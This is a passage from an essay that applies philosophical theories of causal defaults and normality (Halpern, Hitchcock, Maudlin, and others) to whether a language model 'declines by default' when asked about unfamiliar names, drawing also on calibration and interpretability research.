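Another substitute keeps the prompt but removes the item the model is asked to label. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Calibrate Before Use* to correct biases in GPT-3's answers. They gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. The model's answers depended heavily on the choice and order of the examples. It favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words in its training data.

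To measure this preference, they replaced the new review with "N/A". A model without a preference would give each label 50%, but for one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability by its probability on the content-free prompt and rescaled the results to add up to one:

corrected probability of a label ∝ probability on the review / probability on "N/A"

If the model gives a review a 55% chance of being positive, the correction divides 0.55 by 0.618 and 0.45 by 0.382. The results, about 0.89 and 1.18, rescale to 43% and 57%, so the label changes from positive to negative. In practice, the correction used the average of the results for "N/A", a mask token and an empty string. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

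This is a removal default for one prompt, and it includes the effects of the instructions, the examples and their order. Different examples can reverse it without changing the model. The 50% target is also a choice. It makes sense if the two labels are equally common, but if four in five reviews are positive, some preference for "positive" is correct, and the method would remove it.

Later work moved away from empty content. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that words typical of a subject can themselves favour a label, which "N/A" can't reveal, so they used random words from the task's own texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, argue that content-free tokens can introduce a bias of their own, so they average the model's predictions over a batch of real inputs and correct for that average. For example, when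 the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same, a prompt with "N/A" in both places contains two identical sentences, and "yes" is a reasonable reply. Each step gives a better correction for its purpose, but the reference is now the model's typical response to a chosen set of texts rather than its response to nothing, which makes it close to a frequency default.

Replacing a name with "N/A" would be particularly misleading in a test of refusals. A model asked which sport N/A plays has good reason to say that it can't tell, because the question doesn't name anyone. It might say so even if it attempted every question about a named person, however obscure, so its refusal could be a response to the missing name. Every replacement has some property that might affect the decision. An invented name avoids this defect but is unfamiliar, and a common first name may be partly familiar.

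### Whether text generation supplies the missing dynamics

A model that writes more than one token does run repeatedly, and each token it produces becomes part of its next input. The text so far then acts as the state:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ followed by the next token

This process is recurrent, but its state grows at every step and so can't return to an earlier value. It normally ends when the model produces a stop token. Nearly every reply ends this way, whether the model answers or declines, so we can't infer from stopping which of the two is the default.

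Generated text can still settle into stable patterns. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) showed that models that always choose highly likely continuations often fall into loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. Such a loop resembles a stable cycle in a recurrent network. But different openings can lead to different loops, and choosing tokens more randomly often prevents them, so the loops depend on the rule for selecting tokens as well as the model.

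Conversations between two copies of a model come closer to a system left to itself. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes giving two copies an open-ended conversation with minimal instructions. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence, and they often went on to express gratitude and discuss spiritual themes. Anthropic calls this an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move. In separate tests that gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of the conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. This is some evidence that the model moves towards that state from different starting points, and not just that the topic is common. But the copies still received the conversation format and each other's messages as input, and the topics they discussed are little evidence of how the model would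 treat a question about an unfamiliar athlete.

Researchers studying refusals can disturb a reply and see whether it recovers. When Kazei forced Qwen3-1.7B to begin with "As of", the usual opening of its refusals, most replies still ended in an answer. This resembles a system returning to its earlier state after a disturbance, but the question stays in the context throughout. The experiment therefore tests the stability of the model's response to a given question, the counterpart of h* = f(h*, x) with x held constant. Removing the question would not make this a test of a resting state, because the model would have nothing to answer or decline.

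## How theories of causation use defaults

Philosophical theories of *actual causation*, which concern whether one particular event caused another, also use defaults. Some of these theories treat a resting state as the default. Others derive the default from laws, statistics or social rules, so even a network with no resting state could in principle have a default.

### Two situations with the same equations

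Many philosophers describe a situation with *structural equations*, which state how each variable would respond if someone changed the others. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, use the example of a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a lit match, either of which would have been enough to burn the forest. If L, M and F are 1 when there is lightning, a match and a fire, and 0 otherwise, then

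F = max(L, M)

The obvious test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Both the lightning and the match fail this test, because each would have burned the forest without the other. A definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore lets us change something else before we apply the test. Without the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause, and so does the match by the same reasoning. The definition allows us to remove the match only if the lightning would still lead to the fire, even when we hold any of the events between them as they actually were.

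Now suppose that an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Let A be 1 if the assassin leaves the coffee alone, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives:

S = max(A, B)

This is the equation for the fire with different letters, and all three variables again equal 1. The definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. Most people disagree, since there was no poison to neutralise. A theory that uses only the equations must treat the match and the antidote alike, which Halpern and Hitchcock call the *problem of isomorphism*.

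In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hall (2007) argues, as many others do, that structural equations fall short because they do not distinguish an object's default states from departures from those states.

### What happens unless something interferes

Under Newton's laws of motion, a body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, and a separate law states how a force changes the velocity. Maudlin calls laws of this form *quasi-Newtonian* in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* (2004). They describe how things behave when nothing acts on them, called their *inertial* behaviour, and the conditions under which they deviate from it. On this account, an effect is a deviation from inertial behaviour, and its cause is whatever interfered.

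Suppose a particle at rest starts to move, and only one other particle has come close enough to exert a force on it. Their collision caused the motion, even if other particles would have hit the first one had the second missed. We can know this without knowing what would have happened if the two had not collided.

Other laws lack this form. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. An occupied cell has no tendency to stay occupied or to become empty. At this level, the cause of a cell's state is the whole three-by-three pattern one step earlier.

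Maudlin thinks people prefer to reason in quasi-Newtonian terms and choose categories that allow it. Coroners look for a cause of death because we regard staying alive as what a body does unless something interferes, although staying alive takes constant work.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, builds a similar idea into causal models. Each variable has a *default value*, which we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes, and its other values are *deviant*. The default is usually a state that sustains itself. It can depend on the level of analysis, since a physiologist might regard death as the body's default. It can also depend on history. In the story of Lazarus, whom Jesus raises from the dead, the default is for Lazarus to stay dead. The same state could therefore be the default for one person and deviant for another.

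Hitchcock then proposes a restricted version of the old principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. In his version, a variable should have its default value if all its direct causes have theirs. A network of variables that meets this condition is *self-contained*, and people's causal judgements about it tend to follow the test of whether the effect would have happened without the cause.

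For example, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, a bodyguard withholds the antidote, and the victim dies. If A now stands for poisoning, B for giving the antidote and D for death, then

D = A × (1 − B)

The defaults are no poison (A = 0), no antidote (B = 0) and no death (D = 0). The death depends on both people's choices, but only the link from the poison to the death is self-contained, because D is 0 when A is 0. The link from the bodyguard to the death isn't self-contained, because D is 1 when the poison is present and B is 0. The bodyguard's inaction can't explain the death unless we also mention the poison. Hitchcock calls this kind of link *parasitic dependence* and leaves open whether it is genuine causation.

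Outside self-contained networks, the simple test can also miss causes. If one assassin poisons the coffee and a second would otherwise have done so, the death does not depend on the first assassin's action, even though that action caused it. Ablation misses causes in the same way when later attention heads compensate for the one removed.

### Ranking situations by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock instead rank whole situations by how normal they are. They keep the earlier definition but count an alternative in which the effect does not occur only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The earlier *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) ranked every pair of situations, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock allow some pairs to be incomparable.

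| | Actual situation | Alternative | Is the alternative at least as normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Lightning, match, fire | No lightning, no match, no fire | Yes |
| Coffee | No poison, antidote, survival | Poison, no antidote, death | No, they are incomparable |

The lightning therefore still counts as a cause of the fire, but the antidote no longer counts as a cause of survival. In the coffee case, each situation is more typical than the other in some respect, because people rarely add poison or antidotes to coffee. The ranking can also order several causes of the same event by how normal their alternatives are, which may explain why people usually mention only one.

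"Normal" can mean statistically common, morally right, permitted by a rule, or in line with how something like a heart or an engine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if they considered it wrong or if it broke a policy. Other experiments found a similar effect for norms of proper functioning.

Different norms can also explain disagreements about causation. Suppose a neighbour fails to water someone's flowers in hot weather and the flowers die. Philosophers agree that the flowers would have lived if the neighbour had watered them, but disagree about whether the neighbour's failure caused the deaths. One view is that it did only if the neighbour was supposed to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce each position by changing the ranking.

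Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the equations are objective, even though this flexibility seems to make causation a matter of opinion. They say the ranking matters only when we assign responsibility for an outcome. If they are right, editing a network can test how refusal depends on recognition but not which state is normal, because the ranking doesn't affect what happens after an edit.

### Whether better models make defaults unnecessary

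In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) reject the distinction between default and deviant values. According to Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, one of their main criticisms is that the distinction is unnecessary, because we can solve the problem cases by adjusting the causal model.

The coffee case illustrates this strategy. With A again equal to 1 when the assassin leaves the coffee alone, the equation S = max(A, B) omits the process by which an antidote works. Let N be 1 if the antidote neutralises poison, which requires both to be present:

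N = (1 − A) × B

S = max(A, N)

There was no poison, so N was actually 0. Survival depends on the antidote only if we add poison by setting A to 0. But the Halpern–Pearl definition requires the antidote to secure survival even when N is held at its actual value, and the victim dies if A and N are both 0. The antidote therefore isn't a cause, and we can conclude this without deciding what is normal. The forest fire has no variable like N, because a match can burn a forest whether or not lightning strikes. The two situations therefore have different equations once the model includes enough detail.

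It is hard to say when a model includes enough detail. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* surveys what makes a model *apt*, or suitable for judging causes, and Hitchcock calls the choice "more a matter of art than science". If we added N only because the simpler model gave the wrong answer, we would be using our judgement about the cause to choose the model. Here we have a better reason to add it, because neutralising a poison is a real process that the simpler model leaves out. It is less clear that every problem case has such a process.

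Fischer accepts that the argument from disagreement, as Halpern and Hitchcock present it, is open to a version of the same criticism. Presumably, people who disagree about the neighbour could be using different models rather than different defaults. Fischer still defends defaults as a way to clarify what such disputes are about. Fischer's main example is a dispute about search and rescue missions and the rising number of deaths by shipwreck in 2015 and 2016.

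Other philosophers keep defaults but try to make causal claims depend less on the choice of variables. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* treats default and deviant values as part of any causal model, and seeks a relation that does not vary between models. Gallow (2023), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, presents a theory whose causal claims remain true when variables are added to the model. It also supports Hitchcock's principle of sufficient reason, which cannot be stated without default values.

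Adding detail to the toy model would not settle whether it records recognition or unfamiliarity, since we could recode every added variable in the same way. But someone who agrees with Blanchard and Schaffer doesn't need to settle this. Under either coding, the language model declined to name Michael Batkin's sport and would have answered if it had recognised the name. Interpretability researchers could report such dependences and drop the word "default".

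### Double prevention

Recognition seems to lead to an answer by stopping a refusal. Philosophers call this structure *double prevention*: one event prevents another that would have prevented the effect. They dispute whether it is causation in the full sense. As Maudlin recounts, Ned Hall argued that people typically do not regard it as *production*, the kind of causation in which a cause brings about its effect. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that guns fire by double prevention, yet nobody doubts that pulling the trigger causes the shot. The trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the released spring fires the gun.

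Maudlin explains this by the level of description. A gun's inertial behaviour is not to fire, so anything that regularly makes it fire is a cause, "no matter how the trick is done" inside. One can still say that, at the level of springs and catches, the trigger does not produce the shot. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* similarly holds that whether one event produces another varies with the model, and concludes that causation must be a weaker relation than production. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, includes double prevention among many ways events can be connected, and doubts that there is a single causal relation. On that view, the dispute is partly about how many relations the word "cause" covers.

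The way we divide a scene into objects can also reverse a judgement about prevention. Suppose someone catches a cricket ball that would otherwise have hit a brick wall, with a window behind the wall. Most people first say that the catch did not prevent the ball from hitting the window. When asked whether the catcher or the wall prevented it, they choose the catcher. Maudlin thinks both answers are legitimate. If we treat the wall and the window as one object, a "protected window", the ball was never a threat, so there was no hit to prevent. If we treat the window separately, the ball was a threat and the catcher removed that threat. Under both descriptions, the wall would have stopped the ball if nobody had caught it.

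The "can't answer" circuit allows a similar choice. Let K be 1 if the features for a known name are active, C be 1 if the "can't answer" features are active, and R be 1 if the model answers. In a conversation, a simplified version of the circuit is

C = 1 − K

R = 1 − C

Recognition prevents the "can't answer" state, which would have prevented the answer. If we instead define P = 1 − C and call it permission to answer, the equations become P = K and R = P, an ordinary chain in which recognition leads to permission, which leads to an answer.

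Philosophers have applied Hitchcock's test to poisoners and bodyguards rather than to trained language models, but it extends easily to this circuit. Suppose the defaults are that the model recognises no name and gives no answer. The result then depends on the default for the "can't answer" features:

| Default for the "can't answer" features | Is the network self-contained? | How the answer depends on recognition |
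|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No | Parasitic dependence |
| Active | Yes | Ordinary causation |

If the features are inactive by default, the lack of recognition can't explain why they become active. The explanation has to include the push from the conversation features, just as the explanation of the victim's death had to include the poison. If the features are active by default, only their inactivity needs explaining, and recognition explains it. Renaming C as P changes neither result, provided the same physical state remains the default.

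Researchers who say that Haiku declines by default may be using both assignments at once. In attribution graphs, every feature counts as inactive unless something activates it, which is how Maudlin says non-specialists think of neurons. In the claim about refusals, the "can't answer" features are normally active. The two assignments can coexist at different levels, just as a family doctor can take "alive" as the default and a physiologist "dead", but they give different accounts of what recognition does.

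### Choosing the default for a trained network

To use Hitchcock's test, someone must specify the defaults. The theories suggest several places to find them in a trained network, though applying the theories to networks goes beyond what these philosophers argue.

Under a statistical norm, the default would be the more frequent state in the training data. By Halpern and Hitchcock's definition, recognising Michael Jordan caused the model's answer only if the alternative, in which the model doesn't recognise the name and declines to answer, is at least as normal as what happened. If most names in the training data are famous, that alternative is less normal, so recognising Jordan doesn't count as a cause of the answer, while failing to recognise Batkin does count as a cause of the refusal. If most names are obscure, both conclusions reverse.

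Someone would also have to choose between the pretraining text and the conversations used in post-training. Two networks with identical weights could have different defaults because they learned from different data. This may not be absurd, since the Lazarus example suggests that a default can depend on a system's history. But then no experiment on the network alone could confirm its default.

Norms of function suit cases in which something goes wrong. If the circuit's function is to prevent invented answers, it failed when Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with the wrong paper. Declining to answer would have been more normal by this standard, so recognition counts as a cause of the error, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to repair the model.

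But a function does not usually make one of two states the default. A smoke alarm works properly both when it is silent in clean air and when it sounds in smoke. Likewise, the circuit works properly both when Haiku answers about Jordan and when it declines to answer about Batkin. Its function would make declining the default only if training had also established what the model should do without evidence either way, for example by rewarding it for declining whenever it was unsure.

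The network's own dynamics might provide a default. Maudlin says that we understand computers in quasi-Newtonian terms: a program runs in a certain way until someone presses a key. For a language model, this suggests only that the default is to wait for a prompt, which is neither declining nor answering. Within a single pass, each layer transforms the whole state it receives, somewhat as each step does in the Game of Life.

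The residual stream is a partial exception, because it stays the same except where a layer adds to it. Hitchcock calls a variable *inertial* if its default is its own earlier value, like the velocity of a Newtonian body. Researchers could read token probabilities from the stream at a middle layer, as Lederman and Mahowald did, and treat the result as the default. If it favoured declining for every name, and later layers reversed it only for known names, recognition would be the interference. If it favoured answering for every name, and later layers reversed it only for unknown names, the interference would be unfamiliarity. However, the result could depend on the chosen layer, and a half-processed vector may not represent any reply.

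Maudlin's account also applies to behaviour, where the best categories support the most reliable and informative generalisations. "The model declines unless it recognises the name" and "the model answers unless it registers the name as unfamiliar" make the same predictions when exactly one of the two signals, recognition or unfamiliarity, is present, but different predictions when neither is. If the model declines on a wide range of questions where neither signal is present, the generalisation that treats declining as inertial is more reliable. If it answers them, the other generalisation is more reliable. Either could still fail on new kinds of question, just as the rule that windows stay whole unless something hits them would be less reliable if windows sometimes shattered on their own.
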